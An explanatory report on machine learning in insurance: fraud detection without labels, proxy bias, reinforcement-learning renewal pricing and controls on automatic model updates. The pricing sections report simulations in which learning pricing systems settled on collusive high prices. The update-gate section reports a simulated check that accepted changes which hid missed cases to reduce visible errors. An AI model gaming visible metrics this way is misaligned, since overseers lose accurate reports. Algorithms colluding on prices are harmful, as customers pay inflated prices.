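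The findings also reflect what staff already suspect. Debener and colleagues found that, for glass damage, unusual combinations of car, damage and amount were the better guide to which claims staff referred, while unusual accident circumstances were the clearer sign of confirmed fraud. This is weak evidence about where to look for fraud, because there were only about a dozen confirmed frauds in that group and the pattern did not hold for collisions between cars. It does show that agreeing with staff's suspicions is not always the same as finding fraud.

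Always investigating the most suspicious claims can stop a model from learning. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that predicts fraud from two characteristics, both with a true weight of 1. The insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, which meant one with both characteristics at their maximum. After 1,000 investigations, it could tell that the weights added up to 2 but not what each weight was, and its estimates settled on the wrong values. When it chose claims at random, with riskier ones more likely to be picked, the estimates approached the true weights. The researchers simulated a supervised model and have not proved that their remedy always works. But analysts who tune a label-free detector with investigators' findings would be relying on the same kind of evidence.

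The motor insurer could use 450 of its 500 monthly investigations on the top-ranked claims and 50 on claims drawn at random from the other 49,550. If one of the 50 was fraudulent, the insurer would estimate that it misses about 1,000 frauds a month. An estimate from a single month is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 to more than 5,000. If a year of such checks found 12 frauds among 600 claims, the interval would narrow to roughly 500 to 1,700 a month. The drawback is that some honest customers with ordinary claims would be investigated.

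### Honest customers who look unusual

A detector can single out people with a protected trait, such as ethnic origin, without receiving that trait as an input. The German forests used the country of the accident and free-text descriptions, both of which could stand in for origin. A customer who drives abroad every summer to see family is more likely to have an accident there, and someone writing in a second language may describe an accident in unusual words.

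Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 monthly claims come from accidents abroad, and they make up 100 of the 500 alerts. These claims have a 5% chance of an alert, against 0.8% for the rest, so the customers who file them face investigation six times as often. A supervised model with good labels could learn that claims from abroad are no more likely to be fraudulent than others, but a label-free detector can't, because it flags claims for being rare, and claims from any small group of customers are rare.

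Removing the country from the inputs may not help much if the description still mentions a foreign road. The insurer can compare alert rates between groups of customers if it has lawful access to the necessary data. It can also use the random investigations to check whether higher alert rates are justified, although small groups would need far more than 50 checks a month. The insurer should make the same comparison when it reviews the names given to clusters, because an analyst who labels a cluster "suspicious foreign claims" is treating customers as suspect when the model has only found their claims unusual.

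### How well detection works without labels

Label-free detectors have performed worse than supervised ones in recent tests. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes a joint project with the Bank of England that used artificial payment data from 1.8 million accounts, 1% of them illicit. Every model flagged 1% of accounts. An isolation forest found 6% of the illicit accounts, and a supervised model found 39%. Even on three laundering schemes left out of its training data, the supervised model found 31%, compared with 5% for the isolation forest. Between 92% and 95% of the isolation forest's flags were false alarms. However, experts designed all ten schemes in the data, so the three left out of training may have resembled the others more than a real criminal's new scheme would.

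*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports a similar gap. With a budget of about one alert per 10,000 transactions, an isolation forest was uninformative, and supervised models beat every label-free method. But the supervised models still missed much of the laundering. One of them raised 72 alerts in 1.43 million transactions, 64 of them correct, and missed 1,633 laundering transactions.

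Both tests gave the supervised models plenty of reliable labels, which few firms have. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) argues that real laundering labels are so scarce and subjective that supervised learning is almost infeasible. In insurance, fraudsters also change tactics, which makes old labels less useful. But they also try to look ordinary, and *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) points out that fraud isn't always anomalous and that some anomalies have other causes.

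The most relevant evidence for the motor insurer comes from a field experiment at an insurance company. In *Detecting insurance fraud using supervised and unsupervised machine learning*, Debener, Heinke and Kriebel (2023) found that supervised and unsupervised learning both uncovered new frauds but drew on different information, and they recommend using the two together. A label-free detector therefore seems better used alongside a supervised one than in place of it.

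### Does less supervision mean less control?

The word "unsupervised" means that a model learns without labels, not that it runs without human control. In 2021, BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said that supervisors are not more sceptical of unsupervised than of supervised learning. They reasoned that each type of learning solves different problems, so the type alone doesn't show how risky a use is. They therefore judge each use case by the same criterion.

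Their scrutiny increases with the complexity of the method and its data, the importance of its output, and the degree of automation. When a fraud detector passes claims to an investigator, people still decide the outcome. They have less control over a supervised claims predictor whose estimates feed straight into premiums, even though people supplied every label it learned from. If the insurer let the fraud detector refuse claims automatically, people would have less control over it than over the claims predictor, even though both models would learn the same way as before.

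Missing labels do weaken control in another way, because people can't correct errors they can't see. BaFin expects validators to show how a change in a model's structure affects its output, and its concerns about distinguishing maintenance from a model change also apply to a refitted detector. The motor insurer can list every claim that gained or lost an alert after a refit, but it can't tell whether the new set of alerts is better without further investigations. The German paper deals mainly with financial soundness and sets aside consumer protection and ethics, so its even-handed approach to types of learning doesn't settle how an insurer should treat an honest customer whose claim merely looks unusual.

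## What is left to people when a model learns from its own decisions?

The motor insurer's claims predictor and fraud detector produce estimates and flags for people to act on, but its renewal pricing system sets prices itself. People decide what counts as success and which prices the system may charge. Within those limits, the system sets each customer's price, and it can learn only from how customers respond to the prices it sets.

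### How the pricing system learns

The state is the information the system uses for a decision, such as the customer's age, car, current premium and expected claims. The actions are the options open to it. Suppose the insurer lets it change the premium by −10%, −5%, 0%, 5% or 10%. The reward is the insurer's profit margin if the customer renews, and zero if the customer leaves. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, not an insurance contract. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count, so with a factor of 0.95, €100 next year counts as €95 now. Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best, in case they turn out better than expected.

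Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, describe one of the simplest methods, Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every combination of state and action, and updates one entry after each decision:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + δ × best value in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. Suppose the entry for keeping a customer's price unchanged is €300, the learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. If the customer renews, the insurer earns €50 and still has a customer worth €300, so the bracket comes to 50 + 0.95 × 300 = €335 and the entry rises to about €305. If the customer leaves, the bracket is zero and the entry falls to €255. The people who set the learning rate decide how far a single departure can move later prices.

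A contextual bandit is a simpler learner that also tries actions and learns from rewards, but it treats each decision as separate, as if today's price had no effect on tomorrow's state. Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning*, use one to price new motor policies, assuming that customers arrive independently. Renewals fit this assumption badly, because this year's price affects whether the insurer has a customer to price next year. *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* (2019) therefore treats renewal pricing as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and the action. New business can be sequential too. In *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* (2024), the insurer wants a particular mix of customers,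 so each sale affects which customers it should try to win next.

### One year or many

Suppose a customer pays €500 a year, of which €400 covers expected claims, €50 covers expenses and €50 is margin. Raising the premium by 10% increases the margin to €100 but cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 70%. Over one year, the expected margin rises from 0.9 × €50 = €45 to 0.7 × €100 = €70.

The longer view needs one equation. Let r be the chance of renewal and m the margin, and suppose both stay the same every year. A customer who renews brings in m now and is worth the same amount again a year later, discounted by δ. The value V is therefore r(m + δV), which rearranges to:

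V = rm / (1 − δr)

With a discount factor of 0.95, holding the price is worth about €310 and raising it is worth about €209. The table also shows what happens if the reward stops counting after a fixed number of years.

| Years the reward counts | Hold the price | Raise the price |
|---|---|---|
| One | €45 | €70 |
| Three | €116 | €148 |
| Seven | €207 | €197 |
| All | €310 | €209 |

A three-year reward leads to the same decision here as a one-year reward, though it sounds responsible. Holding the price comes out ahead only from the seventh year. If the reward counts all years, the decision changes at a discount factor of about 0.79. An overseer looking for faults in the software would find none, because the system works correctly in every row of the table. International supervisors advise managers to be open about how a system balances short-term against long-term rewards, and that advice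 is therefore very important for pricing.

A contextual bandit rewarded only for the first year's margin would raise the price. It would hold the price if people put the long-run values of €310 and €209 into its reward, but they would have to estimate those values themselves. Treetanthiploet and colleagues use expected first-year profit because later profits are uncertain and depend on the future market. This is a reasonable concern, because a long horizon makes the decision depend on forecasts that nobody can check for years. For example, if the true renewal rate at the unchanged price were below 84%, raising the price would be better even over the long run.

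### What people can rule out

People have several ways to limit the system besides the reward, and each leaves something for it to decide.

| Setting | What people decide | What the system works out |
|---|---|---|
| State | Which facts about a customer it can use | Which of them affect the price |
| Actions | No change above 10% in either direction | Who gets which change |
| Reward and discount factor | Profit, and over how many years | Which customers are worth keeping at a lower price |
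| Constraints | At least 85% of customers must renew | How to spread price rises within that limit |
| Exploration rate | 5% of prices are random | What to conclude from the responses |

The 2019 renewal study tests two objectives on data from the insurance division of BBVA, a large Spanish bank. One maximises revenue alone, and the other does so while keeping retention, the share of customers who renew, above a set level. Suppose the motor insurer keeps its one-year reward but requires 85% retention. If all customers respond as in the example, the system can raise the price for a quarter of them, because retention is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85%. It will raise the price for that full quarter, since the constraint limits price rises without reducing the reward for them.

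Real customers differ in how likely they are to leave, so the system would raise prices for those most likely to stay. The insurer would meet its retention target while its most loyal customers paid more, which some regulators restrict directly. To prevent this, an overseer needs a limit for each customer as well as an average for the whole portfolio.

A penalty in the reward is weaker still. With a €20 penalty for every lost customer, raising the price would be worth €64 over one year and keeping it unchanged would be worth €43, so the system would still raise it. The penalty would have to exceed €125 to change the decision. A cap on the permitted actions needs no such calculation. Software can check each offer against the cap before it goes out, whereas the insurer learns whether it has met a retention target only after customers have decided.

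### Experimenting on customers

Without exploration, a system can get stuck on an early mistake. Suppose it leaves the price unchanged for its first ten customers. If the true renewal rate is 90%, there is a 7% chance that three or more of them leave. The system would then estimate the renewal rate at 70% or less and value the unchanged price at €104 at most. If it already valued the price rise correctly, at €209, it would switch to the rise and never collect the data that would correct its mistake. The claims predictor similarly lacks data on applicants the insurer turns away, but the pricing system creates gaps in its own data with every price it sets.

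The standard remedy is to choose the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. With a 5% exploration rate, 5,000 of the insurer's 100,000 customers get an experimental price. If the system chooses evenly among the five permitted price changes, about 1,000 customers get each one, including some who would have got that price anyway.

Of the 1,000 customers who get the 10% rise, about 300 leave instead of 100. If the insurer returns those who stay to the old price the following year, each of the original 1,000 was worth on average 0.7 × (100 + 0.95 × 310) = €276 instead of €310. This part of the experiment therefore costs the insurer about €34,000 in future profit. Some customers also pay more purely by chance, since two people with the same car and record could get renewal offers of €450 and €550 on the same day.

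People decide how many customers take part, who is exempt and how much the random prices can vary. These choices also limit what the system can learn. If the insurer exempts customers over 75 to protect them, it won't find out how they respond to other prices. The insurer also can't safely end the experiment once the system has learned enough. Calvano and colleagues phased out exploration in their simulations, but an insurer that did this in a changing market would eventually rely on outdated data about how customers respond.

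### Learning from old records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a new system only on past decisions, so an insurer can avoid experimenting with it. Treetanthiploet and colleagues chose this approach for British price comparison websites, where customers may accept fewer than 2% of an insurer's quotes. A system learning live would get very little feedback from so few sales, and its early prices could be badly wrong. The researchers call live training "prohibitively expensive (and risky)".

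A supervised model stood in for real customers, estimating the chance of a sale from the customer's details, the insurer's price and competitors' prices. For each quote, the simulator drew a customer from recent records, the learning system chose a price, and the supervised model estimated the chance that the customer would accept. The learning system then received the expected profit, which is that chance multiplied by the profit from a sale, so it did not have to wait for a rare sale to get feedback.

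In tests on synthetic data modelled on real motor quotes, the method beat all the alternatives except one that had perfect information about competitors' prices, which no real insurer has. But the test customers were simulated too, so the results are weak evidence of how real customers would respond. The stand-in model is now the most important thing to validate, because if it underestimates how many customers a high price drives away, the learning system will end up charging that price.

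*Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a weakness in methods that predict demand first and then choose the best price. Past pricing decisions can bias the demand estimate, and the search for the best price can turn that bias into poor prices and inflated revenue forecasts. Such forecasts would make the new system look most profitable where the insurer knew least about its customers.

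### Testing a price rule before anyone pays it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new pricing rule would perform from data that an older rule produced. Günther and colleagues start from the inverse propensity score, a method that needs no model of customer demand. For each past customer, it multiplies the reward by a weight:

weight = chance of this price under the new rule / chance of this price under the old rule

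The average of these weighted rewards estimates the value of the new rule. Suppose the old rule left prices unchanged apart from the 5% exploration, and each of the 100,000 customers had a 1% chance of a 10% rise. The insurer can evaluate a new rule that gives everyone this rise by using the 1,000 customers who got it by chance, each with a weight of 100. If 700 of them renewed at a margin of €100 each, the estimate is 700 × 100 × 100 / 100,000 = €70 per customer, which is the correct one-year value. The insurer gets this estimate without applying the rise to the other 99,000 customers.

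This method relies on the random prices, so the insurer must record the chance of each price as well as the price itself. The old rule must also have had some chance of choosing every price the new rule might choose. If the insurer never tried a 15% rise, the method can't estimate its effect.

Even when that condition holds, estimates for small groups are imprecise. For the whole portfolio, the 95% confidence interval around €70 runs from about €65 to €75. Among 2,000 owners of one type of car, only about 20 would have received the rise, and the interval would run from roughly €35 to €105, which is too wide to show whether the rise yields more than the €45 from an unchanged price.

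Günther and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by also using results from nearby prices. Results from a 5% price rise help estimate the effect of a 10% rise, provided expected profit changes with price in the way the analyst assumes. Their method produced much less variable estimates in a simulation of travel insurance. When they used the estimates to choose prices, neural networks could achieve higher average values than the simpler rules, but their results varied more between simulations.

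Evaluating several years of pricing is much harder. With a 1% chance of the 10% rise each year, only about 10 in 100,000 customers would get it twice in a row, even if nobody left. About one in a million would get it three times. Even data on the first few years couldn't settle the choice in the earlier example, so the insurer would need to model customers' later behaviour and would again have to check the model's assumptions. Old data may also describe a market that no longer exists. Treetanthiploet and colleagues report that pricing rules often start to perform worse within weeks.

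Off-policy evaluation gives staff time to examine a pricing rule before it reaches customers. Günther and colleagues suggest gathering data in a separate phase with known random prices, then using it to compare as many candidate rules as the insurer likes before choosing one. Staff should keep some of the data for a final test, because the more rules they compare, the more likely it is that the apparent best one did well by chance.

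### When competitors' systems learn too

These methods treat competitors' prices as part of the background. If a competitor also uses a learning system, each system learns partly from the other's prices. Calvano and colleagues simulated this with two firms that repeatedly chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each firm used Q-learning, saw both prices from the previous round and received only its own profit as a reward. The researchers didn't tell the systems to cooperate or give them any way to communicate.

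The firms learned to keep prices high. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, their profits reached 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. The average was 85% in the main experiment, 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one system to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first firm's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases. The researchers interpreted the response as a punishment that deters price cuts. For economists, such a mechanism distinguishes collusion from prices that merely happen to be high.

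Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16%, because the less weight a system gives to later profits, the less it gains by giving up a quick one. This complicates the earlier lesson about the motor insurer's rewards. A long horizon can stop its system from driving loyal customers away, but it can also help competing systems keep prices high for everyone.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute the punishment explanation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of systems and again got high prices, then switched learning off to examine the resulting rules. When they forced one system to raise its price, the other cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it did after a price cut. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so their return after a forced cut was not evidence that the system had recognised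 cheating.

They also calculated the best response to each system's fixed rule. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best response would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. At least one firm could have gained this way in all but one pair. Calvano and colleagues had found that both firms were already responding optimally to each other in about half of their main runs. The two studies used different training schedules and measured missed profits differently, which may explain part of the difference in their results. The newer result suggests that high prices last because the systems haven't found a better strategy, not because they would lose money by using it.

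This dispute affects how a supervisor could test for the problem. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired systems that had trained separately, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had seen profits collapse similarly, but their systems were still learning and recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. A supervisor who tested one insurer's system against an unfamiliar opponent might therefore see nearly competitive prices. To find the high prices, the supervisor would have to test competing insurers' systems together, which no insurer could arrange alone.

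Looking for punishment may be the wrong test. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can settle permanently on high prices that such a test would miss. It adds that coordination without communication is generally lawful, because collusion in law requires an agreement. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes how prices approach the monopoly level, without threats from either firm, when one firm uses a common class of learning algorithm and the other simply maximises its own revenue. Customers pay the high price either way, so the price level seems a better warning sign for insurance oversight than the strategy behind it.

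Slow learning is a stronger reason to doubt that this will happen soon in insurance. At one typical setting, the systems built by Calvano and colleagues took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years with hourly price changes, although profits began to rise much earlier. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a newer kind of algorithm that could reach stable high prices in about 50,000 rounds. That would take about six years with hourly changes, but 137 years for an insurer that changes its prices once a day. Punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of Frick's tests, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that this kind of test is too weak.

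Most simulations also involve two firms, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, while a motor insurer may face dozens of competitors. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), one study found that profits fell quickly as firms joined the market but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten firms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which enough continued exploration eliminated collusion between Q-learning systems. An insurer that reduces exploration to spare its customers random prices might therefore make high prices easier to sustain.

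The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Frick reports that margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when only one station adopted it. This fits the simulations. However, the researchers couldn't see whether or how the software learned, so the evidence is stronger on the effect of pricing software than on reinforcement learning.

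### Who lets a model learn on live customers?

The published insurance studies don't show that live reinforcement learning is common. The BBVA study used real company data, but that is very different from letting a system experiment with customers' renewals. Treetanthiploet and colleagues, who included staff at the British insurer esure, tested their system on synthetic data, as did Günther and colleagues. Banking research looks similar. *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (2025) used simulated data, designed to reflect card use in Germany, to train systems to adjust credit card limits.

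Treetanthiploet and colleagues also write that the standard approach among insurers in 2023 was to train supervised models on past data and feed their predictions into a separate program that chose prices. Such a system can change prices often, but it doesn't learn by trying random prices on customers and optimizing for a long-run reward.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms, including 19 in the insurance sector, and found that 95% of the insurance firms used AI. Across all sectors, automated decisions with dynamic models made up 2% of AI uses, and fully autonomous decisions made up another 2%. A pricing model that learns while in use would probably belong in one of these categories, but so would other kinds of system. The 2% figures count uses, not customers, so one large pricing system could affect more customers than many small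 ones.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that financial firms report wider use of generative AI and AI agents than of reinforcement learning. The Centre surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Firms assessed themselves, and because participation was voluntary, those most interested in AI may be overrepresented. Neither survey can rule out live reinforcement learning at individual insurers, but both suggest that it isn't the usual way regulated firms use AI.

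*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in real time in actual markets, which favours training a system before it is used. If the motor insurer trains its pricing system offline and then freezes it, staff can validate the locked model before release. But the frozen model no longer tries new prices to learn from them, so the insurer will need a new round of random prices whenever it wants fresh evidence of how customers respond.

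## How can a firm control automatic updates?

Software can carry out almost every step of an update, from detecting that the data have changed to putting a new version into use. The motor insurer's staff keep control mostly by deciding beforehand what the software may change, which tests a new version must pass and what takes over if it fails. The table shows the steps of one monthly update of the claims predictor.

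| Step | What software can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Compare today's customers and claims with those the model learned from | What to measure, and how large a change matters |
| Trigger | Start an update on a date or after an alarm | Whether an alarm calls for retraining, a data repair or patience |
| Retraining | Fit a new version | Which data to use, and how far the model may move |
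| Testing | Run the update gate | The tests and the pass marks |
| Approval | Assemble the results and list the customers most affected | Whether to sign, and which updates need no signature |
| Staged release | Send a small share of quotes to the new version | How many customers, which ones and for how long |
| Rollback | Restore the old version when results cross a limit | The limits, and what to do for customers already affected |

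### Monitoring before the claims arrive

Claims take months to come in, so monitoring usually starts with the customers. Banks have the same problem with loans, and use the population stability index to check a model before they know who will default. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe it as something of an industry standard. The index compares each group's expected share of customers, e, which is its share when the team built the model, with its actual share now, a:

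PSI = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose the claims predictor sorts customers into three risk groups.

| Risk group | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The usual alarm threshold is 0.1, so this shift raises no alarm, although the riskiest group has grown by half. If customers kept moving from the low group to the high one, the index would not pass 0.1 until the high group reached almost 33%. Banks often treat 0.25 as a major shift, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, uses 0.2.

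These levels are rules of thumb, and du Pisanie and colleagues note that they are hard to justify statistically. Formal significance tests, however, flag changes too small to matter when samples are large. With 100,000 customers, a fall in the low-risk share from 50% to 49.5% would count as significant. In small samples, the index is unreliable. If an insurer splits 90 customers into ten equal groups, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.1.

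The index also measures only the mix of customers. If the high-risk group has grown but the model still predicts its costs correctly, premiums will rise with the risk and the model may need no update. If repair costs jump while the mix stays the same, the index is zero and every prediction is too low. Changes can also cancel out in an overall average. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe one shift that raises predicted risk and another that offsets it, so the insurer should calculate the index for each input as well as for the risk groups.

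Once enough claims have settled, the insurer can test the predictions directly. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) proposes a method for insurance pricing that checks whether the model still ranks customers correctly, then whether predicted costs match actual ones, overall and at each price level. The results help staff choose a remedy. If the ranking holds but predicted costs are off, recalibration may be enough. If the ranking has got worse, adjusting the intercept and slope won't fix it, and the team probably needs to refit the whole model.

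### Alarms when nothing has changed

If the insurer tests 20 inputs every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, it should expect 12 false alarms a year even if no input ever shifts. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated for long enough on a stable model. Farran ran seven common drift detectors at their default settings on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 stable observations before a change. Four of the seven raised a false alarm in more than 89% of the streams. Tuning might have helped, but a firm that installs a detector without tuning it could get similar results.

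Farran's alternative starts with one unit of imaginary money and tracks how it would grow or shrink through bets, at fair odds, that the pattern of the model's errors is changing. If the pattern doesn't change, the money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The monitor raises an alarm only at 20 units, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. In the simulations, the false alarm rate was 3.8%.

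This guarantee makes Farran's monitor slower to detect changes. When a change began in one part of the data and spread, the monitor took 1,919 observations on average to detect it, while the best standard detector took 115. The standard detector also raised fewer false alarms over the 2,500 observations, though it has no guarantee for longer periods. Farran's method also needs outcomes, so an insurer would have to wait for claims before it could detect a change.

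A handout from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries suggests a simpler approach, in which staff look more closely at a model when its performance score moves outside error bars that allow for chance. The handout charts a telephone sales model's monthly scores from March 2008 to February 2009 as an example.

### From an alarm to a new version

When an alarm goes off, someone has to find the cause before the firm decides whether to retrain the model. For example, if a supplier starts sending car values in thousands of euros instead of euros, the inputs will shift sharply, and retraining would build the mistake into the model.

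Software can help decide which updates to make automatically and which to refer to a person. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure that retrains only if a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the labels for the training period have arrived, and the model has lost a set amount of accuracy. If it finds drift but either of the other conditions is not met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. They tested it on 13 data streams, eight real and five altered versions of real ones. Across 30 runs on an electricity dataset with an artificial sudden change, the procedure retrained 60 times before the change, while a rule that retrained after every detector alarm did so 510 times. Not all of these retrainings were unnecessary, since the original data also contained some real drift.

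Many insurers update their models on a fixed schedule instead of deciding what should trigger an update. Brauer and colleagues, who work at the German insurer Allianz and at ETH Zurich, report that updates often come every one or two years. This schedule is predictable, but it leads insurers to spend effort on models that still work and to respond slowly when the market changes.

### Limits on how far an update can move

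A firm can cap how far each update moves a parameter. Suppose the cap is 5% a month and new claims would lower the factor for young drivers from 1.6 to 1.5, a fall of 6.25%. Software could stop the factor at 1.52, but the algorithm calculated the other factors to go with 1.5, so the capped formula would fit the data worse than intended. It is safer to hold the update and alert an actuary.

Caps on single parameters can still allow large changes. If three factors each rise by 5%, a customer to whom all three apply pays almost 16% more. A factor that rises by 5% every month grows by 80% in a year without exceeding the cap. The insurer therefore also needs to limit how much any customer's prediction can differ from that of the last version a person approved.

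The team can also make large changes in predictions less likely by anchoring each new model to the old one. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, simulated updates on three public car insurance datasets. They started each new model from the old model's predictions and fitted only what those left unexplained. Compared with fitting from scratch, this cut the average percentage change in predictions by 30% to 88% for two flexible types of model, usually with less than a 1% change in the error measure. But they used a splitting method meant for data without dates, so the test shows that anchoring suppresses noise, not how quickly an anchored model would follow a real rise in repair costs.

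### The update gate

The new version then has to pass the update gate. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, accept that developers can do some early checks, but want independent parties to review that work critically. If developers run any of the gate's tests, independent parties should review those critically too.

For the claims predictor, validators might require better predictions on recently settled claims, no serious loss of accuracy on older ones, good calibration in each large age group, and compliance with the caps. They must also decide what happens when a test can't run. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a language model that trains itself, with a release gate that treats any unmeasured check as a failure. The gate also blocks a release if accuracy falls by more than five percentage points on the test set of any earlier release.

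*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a gate in a regulated setting. In its design for credit checks by AI agents built on language models, the model's parameters stay fixed, and automatic updates can change only the instructions and rules around the model.

Akhtyamov simulated a compliance check that flags or clears alerts about the owners of a business. Partway through a stream of 23,000 alerts, the rule changed, for example by raising the ownership threshold from 25% to 40%. The existing system then flagged too many cases, and software proposed repairs. Simulated analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they saw the false alarms but hardly any of the cases that the system had wrongly cleared.

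The gate tested each proposed change on stored cases with known answers. It admitted a change only if the reduction in errors was statistically clear and no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions became wrong. Over 90 runs, it admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 worsened the error on held-out cases.

Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check, which accepted any change that reduced the visible errors in recent cases. This check let through 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the final system missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs, it missed 80% of such cases on average, while its false alarm rate was 2%, the same as the ideal system's. It had reduced false alarms by no longer flagging many of these cases.

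The gate rejected one proposal that would have made the system ignore formal designations, one of the five grounds for an alert. The change would have removed 287 false alarms but made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong. The motor insurer's fraud detector would face the same danger if it learned only from investigators' findings.

Software could search for a repair, but people had to define a correct decision by encoding the new rule before the gate could work. The stored cases had answers under the old rule, so Akhtyamov recalculated them under the new one. When the old answers stayed in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were the exactly correct repair, because the right change conflicted with those answers. If people encoded the new rule wrongly, the system would adapt to their error.

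In the hardest setting, the gate blocked the correct change in five of ten runs because the change affected so many decisions that random errors pushed it over the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% let the correct change through in all ten runs without admitting a harmful one.

The experiment used only synthetic data and no language model. A fixed rule with random errors replaced the agent, and a random search chose from a list of changes that included the right one. The held-out cases came from the same stream as the gate's test cases, so Akhtyamov calls the absence of harmful changes a weak test. The comparison with the ungated runs is more informative, though the size of the difference depends on the assumption that most missed flags stay hidden.

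### Approval and a trial beside the old version

Once updates pass the gate, the insurer might automatically release those that change no prediction by more than 2% and send the rest to an actuary who has time to examine them. An update that counts as a model change under the applicable rules may need more than her approval. Software can prepare the file she reviews, including the test results, the largest price changes and the rejected alternatives.

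Before the new version sets any prices, the firm can run it beside the old one in a shadow deployment, where both versions score the same live cases but the firm uses only the old version's results. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026) tested this idea by replaying 48 weeks of real cryptocurrency market data. Each retrained version ran for a week beside the current one, which also kept learning, and replaced it only if its forecasts were better by at least a small margin.

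Only 114 of 528 retrained versions passed. On a standard error measure, the resulting forecasts were 0.15% better than with immediate replacement and 0.04% better than with no full retraining. These gains are tiny, but the method also made 78% fewer changes to the live model than promoting every version would have, so there were fewer changes to validate and explain.

Dutta's forecasts could be checked after five minutes, but the motor insurer would need a year or more for a similar trial. Until then, a shadow run can show which customers' predictions would change, but not which version is right. A shadow run is even less informative for the renewal pricing system, because customers never see the shadow prices and so can't respond to them.

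### Releasing the update in stages

A canary release sends a small share of live cases to the new version and compares its results with those of the old one. The insurer could start with 5% of quotes and look for faults that appear quickly, such as missing prices, breaches of the caps or a sudden fall in sales. The insurer would not find out in time whether the new version predicts claims better.

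Sadeghian and colleagues included such a trial in their procedure. The new model first handled 20% of cases, then all of them while the old model ran in the background. The procedure kept the new model only if it did clearly better. With labels arriving 800 cases late, the time from the start of drift to the end of the trial was about 6,390 cases. When one retraining was given no more weight than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 data streams. When retraining was given a high weight, the full procedure beat three simple alternatives at once on four streams, within certain ranges of that weight.

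This is a good argument against a long trial for every update. But the scoring treated all wrong predictions as equally bad, and a faulty release that sets the wrong price for 100,000 customers may harm a regulated firm much more than a few weeks with a slightly outdated model.

Evidence from working systems shows how practitioners control updates more clearly than it shows how well those controls work. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites interviews by Shankar and colleagues in which practitioners said they relied on staged releases, rapid rollback and continuous checks because offline tests couldn't show how a model would behave in use. The interviews don't show how many harmful updates these measures stopped.

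In finance, *ChequeMark* (2026) proposes a cautious retraining process for a model that detects fraudulent business deposits. A 5% fall in the model's 30-day average performance score, or a significant shift in an important input, would raise an alert, and retraining would start only after the responsible staff approved. The retraining system was not yet in use. The paper's proposed test for shifts could also raise many needless alerts at a bank with large volumes, for the reason du Pisanie and colleagues give.

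### Rollback and a simpler fallback

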